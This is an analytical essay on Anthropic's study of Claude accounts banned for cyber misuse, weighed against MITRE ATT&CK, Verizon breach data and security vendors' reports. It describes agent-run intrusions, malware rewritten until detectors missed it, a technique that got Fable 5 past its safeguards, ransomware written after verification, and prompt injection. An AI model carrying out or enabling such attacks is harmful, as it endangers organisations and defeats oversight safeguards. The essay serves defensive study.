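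One objection to new categories is that an agent only makes familiar techniques faster and cheaper, but speed can change what a defender has to do. Moving from one machine to another is still lateral movement, and the defences against it are largely the same. But a security team that needs a day to respond to an alarm may cope with an intruder who takes a week and not with one who takes an afternoon. Guru and colleagues partly accept the objection when they write that the missing behaviours "determine the speed and scale of their operations". MITRE's descriptions of AI use also mention speed and scale. In ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of threats involving AI systems, the entry *Generate Malicious Commands* covers attackers who have a language model write commands during an attack, which may let them adapt more quickly to each environment. This is close to Guru and colleagues' "real-time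 pivot decisions", but an analyst who used only ATT&CK wouldn't come across the entry.

In practice, most ATT&CK users couldn't apply a label for autonomy, because they work from the traces an attack leaves on the victim's systems, where an agent's commands can look just like a person's. Very fast or regular activity is a clue, but scripts produce it too. Often only the AI provider could tell whether an agent was in charge, and only if the attackers used a hosted model.

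### The AI entries in versions 19 and 20

MITRE has accepted labels of this kind before, including in versions 19 and 20. The main entries that involve AI are:

| Entry | Tactic | In ATT&CK since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1588.007, Artificial Intelligence | Resource Development | Version 18 or earlier | Getting access to an AI tool |
| T1682, Query Public AI Services | Reconnaissance | Version 19 | Asking an AI service for information about targets |
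| T1683, Generate Content | Resource Development | Version 19 | Producing text, images, audio or video, with or without AI |
| T1698, Indirect Prompt Injection | Execution | Version 20 | Planting instructions in material that a model will read |
| T1699, Direct Prompt Injection | Execution | Version 20 | Giving a model such instructions directly |

MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers attackers who use a chatbot to identify people to target, work out which technologies an organisation uses or find contact details for phishing. Its two examples are the hacking groups APT42 and Kimsuky. MITRE added the technique even though, as it notes, much of this activity is invisible to the target and hard to detect. A label for autonomy would have the same difficulty.

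MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) mainly covers material for deceiving people, such as fake personas and phishing messages, and excludes malicious code. An attacker who writes everything by hand gets the same label as one who uses AI. GTG-1002 is the example on the technique's main page, but it is listed for the notes that Claude Code kept during the attacks, which are rather different from deceptive material. Those notes helped the operators coordinate the campaign, so this example may be the closest version 19 comes to covering orchestration, though the label alone does not indicate that.

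Version 20's Enterprise part grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques, which matches the nine additions in Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, an independent study guide to the catalogue. Seven of Rees's additions are the two kinds of prompt injection, a technique called Anti-Automation Evasion and its two sub-techniques, and one sub-technique each under Stage Capabilities and Disable or Modify Tools. The other two are probably the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around two-step login, and the removal of data by AI agents. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news article on the release, lists both among the additions.

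If that is the full list, version 20 has no technique for orchestration. Prompt injection manipulates a model, often the victim's, which differs from building an attack around a model of one's own. Data theft by an agent comes closer, but it is only one stage of an attack. The two sub-techniques that Rees marks under older techniques are unlikely to cover orchestration either, because those older techniques concern preparing tools on a server and interfering with security software. Guru and colleagues' third conclusion therefore still seems to hold on this point, even though ATT&CK now covers considerably more uses of AI.

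MITRE distinguishes between degrees of AI involvement in its campaign names. It calls GTG-1002's campaign "AI-orchestrated" and a breach of Mexican government infrastructure, added in version 20, "AI-assisted". Its technique labels don't show this difference. In the Mexican case, MITRE applied the label for written content because the attackers had Claude Code produce forged tax certificates, but the same label could have applied if a person had forged them with a word processor.

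The information Guru and colleagues want is often already in the text beside the labels. In 22 of the 26 entries for GTG-1002, MITRE describes the attackers using Claude Code to carry out or help with the technique. But such descriptions are hard to count across hundreds of campaigns, and they rarely make clear who chose the step. Two extra fields for each observation, one for who chose the action and one for who carried it out, would fix this without a new tactic or technique. GTG-1002's lateral movement would have "agent" in both, with a note that a person had authorised the use of the stolen login details. The same fields would separate the accounts in Anthropic's study whose users only asked for code from those whose users had Claude run it.

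## How the findings compare with evidence from outside Anthropic

Verizon's analysis comes closest to an outside check on the study, because Verizon could compare Anthropic's data with records of actual breaches. It gets those records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and law enforcement agencies. The 2026 edition of its report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only after confirming that an unauthorised party obtained data.

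The check is not fully independent, because any mistakes in Anthropic's labels carried over into Verizon's analysis. Verizon also thanks Kyla Guru and Jacob Klein, two of the study's three authors, as research partners, and it sells network and security services. But its researchers describe themselves as sceptics about attackers' use of AI, and their conclusion that defenders don't yet need to reinvent their defences does little to promote those services.

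### Rare and common techniques

Verizon wanted to find out whether attackers were using AI to do familiar things more efficiently or to do things that attackers rarely do. MITRE's catalogue also lists malicious programs and hacking tools, along with the techniques each one uses. For every technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted how many of these programs and tools use it. Verizon considers a technique common if dozens of them use it and rare if no more than one does.

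The median was 55 programs, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a rare technique. Common uses included disguising files and removing traces of an intrusion. Among the rare techniques, Verizon highlights tampering with the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

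The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) similarly found that in 2025 attackers of every kind used AI to speed up and improve their existing techniques. It also reported that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to a second machine, down from about 48 minutes in 2024. AI may have contributed to this, but so few accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude for lateral movement that it would be rash to credit AI with most of the speedup.

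Verizon's 2.5% is a share of observations, not attackers, so it doesn't show how many attackers are experimenting with rare techniques. It corresponds to at most 247 observations. If each came from a different account, up to 31% of the 793 accounts would have worked on a rare technique at least once. If a few specialists produced most of them, the share would be far smaller. Verizon doesn't say which is closer to the truth.

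The study's best-known label, malware development (T1587.001), is probably missing from this calculation. MITRE links a program to a technique if the program performs it, and programs seldom develop other malware, so almost none should be linked to this label. If Verizon had included it, far more than 2.5% of the observations would have looked rare, because malware development alone makes up 4% of the observations in the June study. Verizon's chart also has only 12.5 observations per account, although the median account used about 15 techniques. If Verizon left out preparation techniques, that would explain the low number per account and part of the gap between its 9,897 observations and the June study's 13,873.

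If so, Verizon made a sensible choice, because the measure doesn't work for preparation. The result then describes what attackers wanted their malware and commands to do, but not how they prepared.

A technique that defenders know well may still be new to the person using it. MITRE's list includes programs that state hacking groups wrote for themselves, which a beginner can't simply download. If Claude writes a beginner a program that does the same thing, the technique still counts as common under Verizon's measure, even though one more person can now use it. Verizon itself expects AI to put well-documented techniques within reach of less sophisticated attackers. Its measure is therefore better evidence of whether defenders know what to look for than of how many people can attack them.

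The measure also can't detect a completely new method, because ATT&CK would have no category for it. Verizon notes that "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK, not unprecedented.

A more practical limit is that ATT&CK's categories are broad. Exploiting a flaw nobody else has discovered gets the same label as exploiting one the manufacturer fixed ten years ago. The first attack is much harder to stop, because no patch exists. If AI began finding new flaws every week, attackers could use them all without changing the median of 55.

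### Phishing, exploits and actual breaches

Verizon also compared the ways into a network that attackers asked Claude about with the ways that worked in real breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the 837 labels for initial access in Anthropic's data, and exploiting software vulnerabilities made up 32%. If AI help made these attacks more successful, both might be expected to start a growing share of breaches. Only exploitation did:

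| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with abused credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Critical vulnerabilities that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of critical vulnerabilities to fix | 11 | 16 |

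Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a new category, pretexting, in which the attacker talks a victim into helping, often by phone. Without that category, credential abuse would have been 16%.

Verizon thinks the flat figure for phishing may mean that AI isn't making it more successful against organisations. This fits with its earlier finding that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Attackers had clearly adopted the technology, but phishing's share of breaches didn't grow.

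A constant share is weak evidence, though, because it also depends on how often attackers use other methods. Exploitation grew so much that it left a smaller share for all the other categories combined. Among breaches that did not begin with exploitation, phishing's share rose from 20% to about 23%. Better email filters could also have offset more convincing phishing emails. And AI might let criminals send equally convincing messages with much less work, which would not necessarily change their success rate. Verizon adds that its data don't cover fraud against individuals, where AI-written messages may work better.

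The rise in exploitation is just as hard to attribute to AI. Verizon has reported growth since its 2024 edition, whose data ends in October 2023, well over a year before the first activity in Anthropic's data. Organisations also had more vulnerabilities to fix and took longer to fix them. Multiplying the median number of critical vulnerabilities by the median time to fix them gives a rough measure of exposure, which nearly doubled in a year. That could explain a 55% increase in exploitation's share even if AI contributed nothing.

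AI could still play a part in this explanation, however. Verizon calls a vulnerability "critical" if it is on a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds vulnerabilities once attackers have exploited them. If AI helps attackers exploit more of them, the list grows and defenders have more to fix. But many of the vulnerabilities on the list are old. Verizon examined the ones that attackers were exploiting on nearly every day of the past year, and four in five dated from before 2024, so attackers had plenty of time to write exploits for those without AI.

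Verizon also changed how it collects data on breaches. It has more contributors than before, and it now gathers cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns and the activity of ransomware groups. A campaign that exploits one flaw at hundreds of companies can therefore add hundreds of breaches to the exploitation category.

The comparison is also limited because Verizon's breach records end in October 2025 and overlap with Anthropic's data for only eight months. They include very little of the study's second half, when Guru and colleagues found that more accounts were at medium risk or above. If AI had begun to cause many more breaches that winter, the 2026 edition would not include them.

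A better test would track attacks on particular vulnerabilities. Anthropic presumably knows which ones the accounts tried to exploit, and one of Verizon's partners has daily records of attacks on known vulnerabilities. If attacks on a vulnerability tended to increase soon after an account had worked on it, and attacks on similar vulnerabilities did not, that would be evidence that AI made a difference.

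Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by the time it was published. In a later passage, it updated a discussion from February 2026 to account for new models that had proved unexpectedly good at finding vulnerabilities that spring.

### What other security companies have found

Security companies that investigate attacks can fill a gap in Anthropic's data, because they may come across attackers who never used Claude. In the autumn of 2026, several of them published cases in which agents ran much of an attack. These companies all sell protection against such attacks and choose which cases to publish.

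Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's security firm Mandiant, responds to recent intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX or similar frameworks. These let AI agents carry out penetration tests, and a criminal can use one against a company that never agreed to a test. Only a month earlier, Google's group had described the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. Mandiant has a direct commercial interest because it sells help to organisations under attack and advertises its services beside the report. Its work gives Google a view of real intrusions, but the report mainly advises defenders and does not estimate how common these attacks are.

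CrowdStrike found ARTEX in two campaigns that October. Its *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes attacks on financial institutions in which the attackers stole data. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the other campaign, in which a group attacked several high-value targets with the help of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another commercial model.

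Anthropic would have had no account to ban in the VAPOR PANDA case unless that second model was Claude. The case shows that the activity Anthropic misses includes serious espionage as well as attempts to get malware quickly, but one case isn't enough to estimate how much it misses.

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike examined four groups whose agents made decisions and executed commands. Two groups had sophisticated harnesses, the software around the model, and two had simple ones, but even those with simple harnesses broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such a campaign on a larger scale is the budget for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge for their models, rather than the difficulty of the engineering. It expects low-skilled hackers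 to become much more dangerous within a year.

This partly supports Guru and colleagues. They found that technical skill was only weakly related to risk, and CrowdStrike's examples of groups with simple harnesses suggest that an attacker no longer needs to be a particularly good engineer. But Guru and colleagues also expect scaffolding to become the feature that distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. If a simple harness is enough, and ready-made ones are easy to get, having one will soon be of little use in identifying those attackers. The number of targets, or the amount of computing an attacker can pay for, might be a better warning sign.

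Four groups are too few to settle this. CrowdStrike may have noticed the two simple harnesses because their users had broken into so many organisations, and dozens of similar attempts may have failed without anyone writing about them. Comparing simple and sophisticated harnesses properly would require knowing how many groups tried each and how often they succeeded.

*Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026), an article for investors, attributes the figure in its title to CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz. The article also suggests that the growing danger is good for the company's results. Kurtz's figure is the share of attacks that involved AI, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 67%, which describes what users did with AI.

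"AI-assisted" could also mean anything from correcting the spelling in an email to running the whole intrusion with an agent. A figure of almost half would be unsurprising if it included spelling corrections, but alarming if it counted only intrusions run by agents. Outsiders would struggle to check the figure under either definition. In the notes to another report, covering July 2025 to June 2026, CrowdStrike cites its proprietary intelligence as the source of all the information, next to a description of its Falcon security platform.

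Palo Alto Networks, a competitor of CrowdStrike's, has published evidence on whether victims can tell that an agent was responsible for an attack, which Anthropic's data can't show. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools, which fits Verizon's finding about familiar techniques, but they left distinct traces. If such traces prove reliable, ATT&CK's ordinary users could apply a label for autonomy after all, at least in some cases. However, Palo Alto Networks also has products to sell in this area, and attackers who learn what gives their agents away will presumably try to change it.

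OpenAI also reports on malicious use of its models but, like Anthropic, can describe only the misuse it detects. Both companies have reason to look vigilant without making their products look dangerous. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) contrasts the two companies' reporting and credits Anthropic with analyzing several campaigns in depth and providing technical indicators that security teams can use.

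The security companies broadly agree that attackers now use agents to run intrusions, often with ordinary tools. Their agreement is less convincing because they all profit from concern about AI. But victims and rival companies can contradict specific claims about the South Korean campaign and the other named cases, so those claims deserve more trust than general statements about the threat. The cases show that agent-run attacks happen outside Anthropic's platform, though not how often.

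### Anthropic's later cases

The cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report run from December 2025 to August 2026. The first few months overlap with the study, so some of the people involved may be among the 832 accounts. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and Martin points out that it gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Anthropic's statement that agents directly executed or orchestrated most of these operations therefore applies only to the chosen cases, and doesn't show that most misuse of Claude now works this way.

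The cases are still useful for testing general claims, because one good counterexample can be enough to refute a claim. One such claim is Verizon's finding that attackers used familiar techniques. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose members were undergraduates, that had AI agents search for vulnerabilities around the clock. The group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Another of its workflows, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in one month.

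A French-speaking hacktivist working alone did something similar on a smaller scale. They used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software, and used it to break into at least four websites. They took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, sums up the cyber part of the report as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". This fits most of the cases but understates what was new in these two. Exploiting a flaw in a website is an old technique, and Verizon would count it as one, but the owners of those four websites had no patch to install. Anthropic's cases show that an attack can be new even when its technique is known, but they don't overturn Verizon's result, which covers earlier activity and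 far more attackers.

Anthropic links one Russian-speaking espionage group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies have attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it went undetected. Malware authors have always done this, but it took time, and defenders relied on that delay. Anthropic suggests that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can create them. Verizon similarly advises defenders to prepare for faster versions of familiar attacks.

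Several of the most serious cases involve cloud services, which Guru and colleagues found were targeted less often by the 832 accounts than in real intrusions. Members of a criminal network that Anthropic associates with the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into software companies and used that access to reach their customers. In one case, they used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Attackers may have become more interested in cloud services since the study, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising requests to attack them. Anthropic may also have chosen these cases because the damage was so great.

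According to Anthropic, people still made some of the important decisions, generally setting the targets and reviewing what the agents had stolen, much as GTG-1002's operators did. More kinds of attackers can now work this way. GTG-1002's operators had to build their own software in 2025, but Anthropic now reports similar methods among criminals and lone hacktivists as well as state groups. Public frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of the same scaffolding to anyone who downloads them. This bears out Anthropic's earlier prediction that less experienced groups would be able to run such attacks, although hand-picked cases can't show how many do.

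The September cases also show a weakness in counting accounts. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Such activity at first appears to Anthropic to come from the legitimate customer who owns the key, so an attacker could be missing from a study of banned accounts, or appear in it as several unrelated accounts. Stolen keys also remove the cost of tokens, which CrowdStrike considers the most important obstacle, because the victims pay.

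Every cyber case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. Those safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have had less access to these models or used them undetected.

Models have improved much since the study's data ended in March 2026. That April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute. By 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They had no human help, but their safeguards were off, no defenders responded, and a setup error gave them some extra initial access.

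## What Anthropic and defenders did with the results

Guru and colleagues say the 832 accounts shaped several changes to the way Anthropic detects and blocks cyber misuse. Anthropic began giving selected defenders its strongest model on 7 April 2026 and started verifying security professionals later that month, weeks before the study came out, so its publication can't have prompted either change. But Anthropic's investigators already knew about most of the accounts by then, so the findings may have influenced both programmes.

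### Detectors for risky techniques and autonomous use

Anthropic uses two kinds of automated detector. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks what a user asks and what the model writes. A probe looks for patterns associated with misuse in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a request. In principle, a probe could detect a malicious purpose behind innocent wording, but Guru and colleagues don't report how well their probes work.

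They are expanding both to catch the techniques that go with high ARiES scores, such as lateral movement. This is a reasonable priority, but even a perfect detector of lateral movement would have found only 54 of the 832 accounts.

The change could also distort the next study, much as better detection may have inflated the measured rise in risk in this one. The new classifiers should find more accounts that use lateral movement, and could give those accounts higher scores.

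Anthropic is also developing signals for autonomous misuse, such as an agent carrying out many steps alone, deciding where in a network to go next, or using attack tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software). The signals are based mostly on one case, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. But ordinary users of Claude Code produce nearly all of them, for example when they have it fix a failing test. Autonomy therefore helps identify misuse only when combined with evidence about what system the agent is working on, and Anthropic often can't tell whether that system belongs to the user.

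### Blocking requests as they arrive

Besides banning accounts after misuse, Anthropic blocks individual requests in real time. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two categories of work that Anthropic blocks by default. "Prohibited use" is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. "High-risk dual use" covers work that both attackers and hired testers do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools. Defenders can apply for permission to do dual-use work.

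The safeguards respond to some of the study's most common activities, including malware development. But the malware label covers both prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and dual-use work, such as writing a backdoor for an authorised test. The 560 accounts with that label therefore don't show how many users the safeguards would have stopped outright.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with stricter classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it harder to disguise an attack. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

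### Why most flagged users can be innocent

An invented example shows what such a margin costs. Suppose a company has a million users, of whom one in a thousand is an attacker. Its detector flags 95% of the 1,000 attackers and only 1% of the 999,000 innocent users. That sounds accurate, but it flags 950 attackers and 9,990 innocent people, so 91% of the flagged users have done nothing wrong. The company can make the detector stricter or more sensitive, but every setting has a price:

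| Attackers it flags | Innocent users it flags | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Innocent share of flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 56% |
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 99% | 3% | 990 | 29,970 | 97% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom row catches 40 more attackers but also flags 19,980 more innocent users, about 500 for each extra attacker. That may be acceptable if a flagged user only loses one answer or gets it from a weaker model, but it would be very hard to defend if the user lost the account.

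A second check makes bans more reliable. If investigators examined everyone in the middle row, confirmed 95% of the attackers and wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent users, about 900 attackers and 100 innocent users would remain, and the innocent share would fall from 91% to 10%. A high share of false alarms among blocked requests therefore doesn't imply that most of the 832 accounts were innocent.

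In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic admits that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The classifier therefore inconvenienced innocent users to block something an attacker could easily get elsewhere.

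### Why security testers are affected most

False alarms don't fall evenly on innocent users. Suppose 5,000 of the 999,000 innocent users are professional security testers, and the detector flags 80% of them because their requests look like an attacker's. Those testers would account for 4,000 of the 9,990 false alarms in the middle row, or 40%, although they make up only half a percent of innocent users. Reading the requests more closely wouldn't help much, because a tester differs from an intruder in having the client's permission.

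Security researchers began complaining publicly in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker couldn't resume several exploit-development sessions. Others found that earlier material in a conversation could cause Claude to reject even a simple follow-up, so they had to start again. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on a question about new configuration options in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code.

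In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user whose prompts mostly failed tried to apply for verification. Anthropic referred the user to Cursor, and Cursor replied that it was working on verification but would offer it to enterprise customers first. The law firm Mishcon de Reya tested Fable's safeguards itself and reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that they blocked routine security work of no use to an attacker.

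Such complaints prove that false alarms happen, but not how often. Some researchers had a much easier time. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes one whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. The newsletter considers the block justified.

Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work even after approval, and says it is trying to reduce both. With Fable 5, it knew the false alarms would frustrate people but accepted them so it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Neither explanation includes a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

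### Verifying defenders

The Cyber Verification Program is Anthropic's main answer to the testers' problem. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
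| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

All applicants must verify their identity. Those who want Red Team Access must also provide evidence such as professional accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain prohibited in every tier.

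In the invented example, approving all 5,000 testers would remove 4,000 false alarms without letting any attackers through, as long as no attacker got approval. But 86% of the users still flagged would be innocent, because ordinary users cause the other 5,990 false alarms.

Keeping attackers out of the programme is difficult. Helton got approval within days in April 2026 and thought the vetting was weak. Helton reports that Claude Code then wrote ransomware, which Anthropic's rules prohibit even for verified users. Anthropic had also wrongly blocked a harmless request from Helton.

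Applicants' evidence can also be misleading. Companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, and Anthropic invites bounty hunters, among others, to apply for Defense Access. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a criminal who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who also claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Because a record of legitimate work doesn't rule out crime, the programme has good reason to usually require that Anthropic can keep members' data and check it later.

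Stricter vetting makes access harder for small businesses. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, so a freelance penetration tester must apply as a firm. The firm needs at least two certified testers unless it has an accreditation or something similar, such as credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability. Approval at first covers only an organisation's own systems, so testing a client's network, which is how most penetration testers earn their living, requires a separate application.

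### Early access to the strongest model

Anthropic based Project Glasswing more on what it expects stronger models to do than on the 832 accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported that the project launched in April, when selected companies got access to the unreleased Claude Mythos model. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had anything comparable. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

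In August 2026, Anthropic began offering some of the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), security products can run the model in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Customers can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

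A head start helps defenders only if they use it, and Verizon found that organisations were already taking longer to fix critical vulnerabilities. A model that finds more flaws could just add to the backlog of unfixed ones unless it also helps write, test and install the fixes.

*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) points out that selective access also gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. Governments can influence access too. On 12 June 2026, after learning of Amazon's findings, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. About 100 security leaders demanded a reversal, arguing that the order disarmed defenders while a model from the Chinese company Zhipu filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable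 5 ban hurts defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

### Monitoring without holding the data

A detector that examines each exchange separately and then discards it will probably miss an attack made up of harmless-looking tasks, like GTG-1002's, so Anthropic needs to compare activity across sessions and accounts. Starting with Fable 5, it kept data for 30 days. Before that, many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and they found the new rule hard to accept.

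Anthropic's proposed solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026) covered the announcement on 2 September in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of activity for serious misuse, including signs of stolen login details, and send alerts straight to the customer. Anthropic's employees don't need to see any of it. Anthropic had hoped to make the system broadly available in the autumn, but it still wasn't by early December.

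The arrangement works well when a customer's access keys are stolen, because the customer can tell whether unfamiliar activity came from its own staff. It works less well if nobody reads the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to assign their own staff to review them. The arrangement may also make Anthropic's future research less complete, because cases that only a customer has reviewed might never be included in later studies.

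### What bans can't do

A banned attacker can open another account, steal a legitimate customer's access, or switch to a different model. There seems to be no public figure for how often this happens.

The best evidence on new accounts comes from a different kind of abuse, collecting Claude's answers to train other AI models. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to do this for Alibaba's own models. At the peak they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account, so losing one account would have reduced their capacity by about 0.03%. A determined group can evidently create accounts on a large scale, though few criminals have Alibaba's resources and a hacker may need only one account at a time.

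Attackers may find it easier to switch models than they used to. CrowdStrike's VAPOR PANDA case involved a model from DeepSeek. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced the few Anthropic cybersecurity abilities that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness. If attackers can do the same, banning them from the best model will set them back but seldom end their campaign.

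Anthropic could measure part of this by linking new bans to old ones through payment details, devices or reused code, and publishing the share that match. Comparing these details with other AI companies would identify some of the people who switch providers, but not those who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Bans are still useful because they interrupt attacks, and anyone who returns risks being detected again. The investigations that lead to bans can also result in warnings to victims, as happened with GTG-1002.

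### Advice to other organisations

Guru and colleagues advise defenders to fix vulnerabilities faster, share intelligence about threats and use AI as seriously as attackers do. The advice to fix vulnerabilities faster has the best support, because Verizon found that a growing share of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. An organisation that leaves a known flaw open for weeks is at risk whether or not AI caused that increase. Faster patching can't stop attacks on unreported flaws, so organisations also need to detect intruders who get in.

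Mishcon de Reya recommends detecting malware by its behaviour instead of by signatures (known features of existing malicious files). Anthropic's data partly support this, because most of the accounts worked on disguising files, though they may not have succeeded. Verizon's finding that most of the techniques were familiar supports it more strongly. Claude can help an attacker produce a file that no security company has seen before, but if the program then copies stored passwords, defenders already know what that behaviour looks like.

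Behavioural detection also has weaknesses. The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's September report kept rebuilding its malware until security products, some of which may judge behaviour as well as signatures, no longer detected it. Administrators also use many of the same commands as intruders, so a company's security team faces the same false-alarm problem as Anthropic. Because so many of the accounts were used to work on impairing defences, it would be sensible to treat it as a warning when a computer's security software suddenly stops reporting, and to store that computer's logs elsewhere.

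The September cases also support stricter control of passwords and access keys. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left in the code. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to replace certain access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Other organisations could adopt similar rules without buying anything from an AI company.

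The study gives weaker support to Mishcon de Reya's advice to secure MCP connections. The firm writes that attackers are already targeting businesses' MCP systems, "as this report demonstrates". But GTG-1002 used MCP to connect Claude to its own attack tools, which doesn't show that the group attacked anyone else's connections. The advice may still be sound, because Anthropic's September report mentions criminals who plant malicious instructions for companies' AI systems to read.

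Security vendors tend to recommend the kind of product they sell. Escape, whose platform automates offensive security testing, argues that defenders need to run such tests continuously. An executive at the security company ArmorCode argues in a SecurityBrief article that access to Claude will improve "Unified Exposure Management", the approach behind ArmorCode's service. Either may be right, but Anthropic's study doesn't test these claims, because it recorded what attackers asked Claude to do and not what protection their targets had. A potential customer would need other evidence, such as how often a product finds a serious flaw before an attacker does.
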